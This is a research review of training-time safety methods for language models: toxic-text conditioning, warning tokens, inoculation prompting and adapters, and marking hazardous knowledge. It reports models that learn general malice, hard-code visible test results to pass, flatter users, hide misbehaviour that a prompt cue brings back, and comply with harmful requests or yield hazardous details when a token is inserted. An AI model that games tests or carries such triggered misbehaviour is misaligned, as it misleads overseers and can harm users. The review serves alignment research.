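Training on toxic text made the model more toxic without a correction but less toxic with one. However, medium and strong corrections raised the loss more for the model trained on toxic text, so it is fairer to compare results at a similar loss. With a weak correction, that model was less toxic on both sets of prompts. At a loss of about 2.87, it was far less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3).

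As the share of 4chan text increased, the corrected models became less toxic until it reached 10%, then more toxic again, though they stayed less toxic than the clean model. With ordinary fine-tuning on good answers, the toxic text helped only slightly, lowering the ToxiGen score from 39.3 for the clean model to 37.6 for the 10% model. It helped much more with preference training, where the scores were 38.9 and 27.5.

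Li and colleagues also report that, under strong correction, hostile prompts succeeded 38.5% of the time against the 10% model, compared with 46% against the clean model. With 200 prompts, chance could explain that difference, and the strong correction had damaged the 10% model more. Toxicity is easy to recognise from a text's wording, so these results may not carry over to false statements in good prose.

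### A warning token for harmful text

Li and colleagues left the toxic text unmarked. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on text with a special warning token inserted at random positions throughout every harmful passage, and never in safe text. The warnings made up 5% of the passage's length, which worked better than 3% or 10%.

In conditional training, a user puts the label in the prompt, but here the model learns to predict the warning token, so it becomes a detector of harmful text. A model that matched the data would give the warning a probability of about 5% at each position in clearly harmful text, and zero in clearly safe text. If it estimated a 40% chance that the text was harmful, the probability would be 2%.

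Maini and colleagues use this signal in a version of beam search, which builds several candidate texts at once:

1. Extend each candidate with each of its most probable next tokens.
2. For every extended text, compute the probability that the next token would be the warning.
3. Discard the half of the texts with the highest probability of a warning.
4. Of the rest, keep the texts that are most probable overall, and repeat.

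The search compares candidates only with each other, so it keeps half of them even if all are harmful. The signal could also fade over a long answer. Only about 0.6% of harmful 100-token passages would contain no warning (0.95¹⁰⁰), so after a long stretch without warnings, a model that matched the data would assign a higher probability to the text being safe.

The warning token was one of several measures. Maini and colleagues used a classifier and a language model to rate web text for harm from 0 to 5, and another model to rewrite the harmful text. That model rewrote text rated 1 to 3 as explanations that put the subject in context, and text rated 4 or 5 as conversations in which an assistant refuses a request. The researchers also turned these conversations into moral lessons.

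They then fine-tuned each model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuned it again on school maths problems. The maths contains nothing harmful, but such training often weakens a model's refusals. The table shows how often the models then complied with harmful requests.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only text rated 0 | 43.8% |
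| Adding rewritten explanations | 33.6% |
| Adding refusals | 25.1% |
| Adding moral lessons | 20.0% |
| Adding the warning token | About 8% |

Most of the improvement came from the rewritten text. The warning token and the search that uses it account for at most the last 12 points, and the table doesn't separate their effects.

Maini and colleagues also tried introducing the token only in fine-tuning, and about 30% of harmful requests succeeded. They conclude that the token has to be part of pretraining. But they say that model had standard pretraining, which suggests that it also lacked the rewritten text. If so, the right comparison is 38.8%, and introducing the token late lowered the success rate by about nine points.

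### When to introduce the measures

In a follow-up, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of model on 600 billion tokens. They introduced the rewritten text and warning tokens at the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never, and used only safe text until then.

The best time to introduce the new material depended on how the models generated text. With ordinary sampling, the safest base models were those that got it after 20% or 60% of training, and the model that saw only safe text was the least safe. After the extra fine-tuning on maths, starting at 20% was best. With the search that avoids warnings, starting immediately was best, presumably because the model had more practice at predicting the warning. A simple classifier also separated harmful from safe text most cleanly in the models that had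 seen warnings from the start.

Models that started later also saw less of the new material, so the experiment varies both timing and amount. The amount alone can't explain the results with ordinary sampling, because the models that saw the most were not the safest.

Training only on safe text also reduced the model's knowledge. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the model trained on the rewritten text from the start scored 12.7%, and the model never trained on it scored 6.0%. Their average scores over seven tests differed much less, at 37.2% and 36.1%.

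### Asking for the bad behaviour during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning data can contain a useful skill and a bad habit in the same answers. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) points out that filtering out the bad habit then removes useful examples too and may leave only a small clean set. In 2025, two teams (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues; Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues) independently tested another remedy in papers both titled *Inoculation Prompting*. They put an instruction asking for the bad habit before the training examples, fine-tuned as usual, and left the instruction out when they used the model.

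Tan and colleagues first tried this with harmless habits. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without any added instruction, the model learned both habits and applied them to unrelated requests. When every training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals, though somewhat less than without the instruction. When the instruction was to use capitals instead, the model later often answered in Spanish but didn't use capitals.

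Tan and colleagues then studied the same problem as Wang and colleagues, in which training on bad answers in one field makes a model malicious in general. They used three datasets: insecure code, answers that cheat on a task, and odd tastes in art and music. Putting "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the training examples prevented nearly all of the general malice in each case. However, when tested without the instruction, the models still showed the narrow habits they were trained on, which the instruction had not described. For example, the model trained on insecure code still wrote insecure code.

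Wichers and colleagues tried to keep the model from learning the narrow habit itself. In one test, they fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B only on programming answers that passed the one visible test by hard-coding its result. They tried four instructions that asked for this cheating, and with two of them the trained model wrote more correct programs than it had before training. The answers still taught it Python syntax and how to respond to a request. The method also reduced flattery in maths answers, hostility in replies to Reddit posts, and reliance on a misleading cue in restaurant reviews.

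Small changes in an instruction's wording can greatly change its effect. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced flattery, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing the instructions that most strongly bring out the bad behaviour in the model before training. In four tests, the correlation between how strongly an instruction did this and how well it later worked was between 0.57 and 0.90. This method requires developers to know which behaviour they want to prevent.

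### Why the instruction works

An inoculation prompt resembles a quality label for bad text, but it can work without any good examples. If every training example includes the instruction, the data contain no examples of how the model should behave without it, so its behaviour in that case depends on how the training generalises.

Tan and colleagues propose that the instruction makes the bad habit less surprising, so training changes the model less. This could work because the slope of the log loss is smaller when a token is already likely. Suppose that a model gives the first Spanish token of an answer a probability of 0.01 after a neutral prompt and 0.9 after an instruction to speak Spanish. The size of the slope with respect to that token's logit falls from 0.99 to 0.10. The instruction doesn't make capital letters more likely, so training continues to teach them.

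An instruction should then work only if the model already connects it with the habit. To test this, Tan and colleagues taught a smaller model that Bob speaks Spanish and Alice writes in capitals, then trained it on capitalised Spanish. "You are Bob" prevented the model from learning Spanish about as well as a direct instruction did, but "You are Alice" was less effective at preventing it from learning to write in capitals.

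Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, measured Qwen2.5-7B's loss on a set of malicious answers before training. It averaged 3.70 nats per token. Instructions asking for malice lowered it to 3.36, and neutral instructions raised it to 3.83. After ordinary training on these answers, the model scored 91.7 out of 100 for malice, compared with 31.6 when each training example included one of three malicious instructions. Training with neutral instructions left 95% of the malice, so the large reduction requires more than a difference between the training and test prompts.

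But lowering the loss can't be the only way to protect a model. Grant and colleagues also tested preventative steering, which pushes the network's internal activity toward malice only during training. At the strength they used, it raised the loss to 3.97 but protected the model about as well as the instructions did. The steering pushed the network further toward malice than was needed to match the training answers, so training moved it in the opposite direction. Steering also removed much of the malice from models that already had it, while inoculation removed very little.

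Repeating a single instruction protected the model better than alternating among several. In a test on flattery, the model scored 94.1 after ordinary training, 41.1 with three alternating instructions, and 5.6 on average with a single instruction. But the strongest protection also kept the model from learning harmless habits. When the malicious answers were all in capitals, even the three alternating instructions cut the use of capitals from 99% to 55%. *Shifting the Gradient* counts the prompt's tokens toward the loss, which made this side effect stronger.

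These results suggest that the model partly ties whatever it learns to the exact training prompt. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites work by Riché and Warncke that attributes part of the benefit to this effect, which any fixed prompt can produce.

### Prompts that bring the behaviour back

The main drawback of inoculation is that the model can still behave badly. Tan and colleagues trained models on insecure code with an inoculation prompt, and found that various prompts could still bring out general malice. One of these prompts only described the model as a writer of code. They quote it as "You write insecure code" in one place and "You write secure code" in another. The result would be much more surprising with the second wording.

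Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, conclude that a model can pass standard tests after inoculation and still be as malicious as an untreated one when the prompt contains the right cue. They found that mixing good examples into the bad data, or fine-tuning on good examples afterwards, can leave the same problem. The good examples that Wang and colleagues used to remove general malice may therefore have left some malice that appears only after a cue.

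Inoculation can also make a model more willing to misbehave on request. Wichers and colleagues saw this in two of the six models they tested. They suggest adding examples in which the model refuses such requests.

Researchers have since tried to make the trigger harder to set off by accident. *Don't Inoculate Everything* adds clean examples without the inoculation prompt, which makes the method similar to training with two labels. It also describes a version in which the prompt works only with the right password, and the clean examples contain wrong ones.

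O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, replaced the instruction with a new token. Such a token doesn't inoculate by itself, because the model associates nothing with it. So they first trained a 120-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens of documents explaining that AI systems misbehave only in a "quarantine" setting, marked by the token. They then fine-tuned the model on risky advice with the token in the prompt, and tested it without the token.

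The model gave risky advice at a rate of 0.21, compared with 0.49 for a model that had the same prompts but not the documents. On six tests of broader misbehaviour, the rates were 0.17 and 0.41. An ordinary inoculation prompt reduced risky advice more and did about as well on the broader tests. Prompts that resembled the training prompts still brought the behaviour back, even without the token. The benefit also didn't carry over reliably to models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters.

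### Putting the bad habit in a removable part

Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, replace the prompt with an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a model. They first train one adapter on examples of the bad habit alone and freeze it. They then attach a second adapter and train it on the mixed data. Since the first adapter already produces the bad habit, training puts less pressure on the second to learn it. The finished model keeps only the second adapter.

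A user can't type a set of weights into a prompt, so the model should have no trigger. To check this, Riché and colleagues tried prompts that shared words or sentence structure with the inoculation prompt, prompts that contradicted it, such as "You are not a malicious, evil assistant", and prompts about the subject of the training data. In three experiments, each with 1,920 answers to questions that test for malice, such prompts brought the bad behaviour back in models trained with inoculation prompts. They found no new triggers in models trained with the basic adapter. An automated search for harmful prompts also found none, although a search can't prove that none exist.

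Adapters also work when no instruction can bring out the habit. For example, models trained for safety refuse to write hate speech, so asking for it during training doesn't make the examples less surprising. In this case, adapters suppressed hate speech but inoculation prompts did not.

The basic adapter kept less of the good behaviour than inoculation prompts did. Two versions that adjust the adapter's strength for each token kept more, but allowed more triggers. Averaged over nine experiments, the adapters had the best trade-offs between suppressing bad behaviour and keeping good behaviour, but the margins of error were too wide to show how large their advantage was.

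### The case for removing the text

Removing text from the training data can give a kind of protection that marking it as bad can't, and this is clearest for dangerous knowledge. Users can't prompt a model into revealing a fact that it never learned and can't work out.

Lee, Han and Yun (2026) argue in *Mark, Don't Erase* for keeping hazardous knowledge and marking it. They continued training Qwen2.5-14B on biology papers with a special token in front of the hazardous sentences. They then trained the model to refuse hazardous questions unless the token came just before the answer. Without the token, its accuracy on hazardous biology questions fell from 79.2% to 17.9%, while its average on general knowledge and ordinary biology fell only from 79.7% to 74.2%. A model trained on refusals without the hazardous answers scored 1.9% on the hazardous questions, but its average on the other tests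 was only 47.9% because it also refused many harmless questions. It refused 97 of 166 ordinary virology questions, while the model trained with the token refused 33.

Lee and colleagues also varied how many of the hazardous answers in the training data were correct. Models that retained more hazardous knowledge were better at refusing hazardous questions without refusing others, although the correlation was moderate (0.54 over 24 runs). This supports the view that a model needs hazardous knowledge to refuse the right questions.

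But when the model had to write its own answers, 6.9% of its responses to hazardous questions still contained usable details, down from 45.0% before training. Lee and colleagues assume that the provider keeps the weights private and controls the token. Typing the token into a question didn't make the model give hazardous answers, but someone with the weights could insert it just before the answer, where the model learned to respond to it.

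The case for removal is therefore stronger for models with public weights. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which Sam and colleagues cite as an example of complete filtering, argues that this filtering makes the safeguards in such models resistant to tampering. To provide that protection, the filter must still catch nearly every copy of the dangerous text, and a user could supply the missing facts in a prompt.

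*Safety Pretraining*'s poor results from training only on safe data are weaker evidence against removing harmful data than they seem. The paper measures how often a model complies with harmful requests, and a model can learn to comply from ordinary text. A model that readily agrees to explain how to make a pathogen, but has never read how, may be less dangerous than one that knows how and usually refuses.
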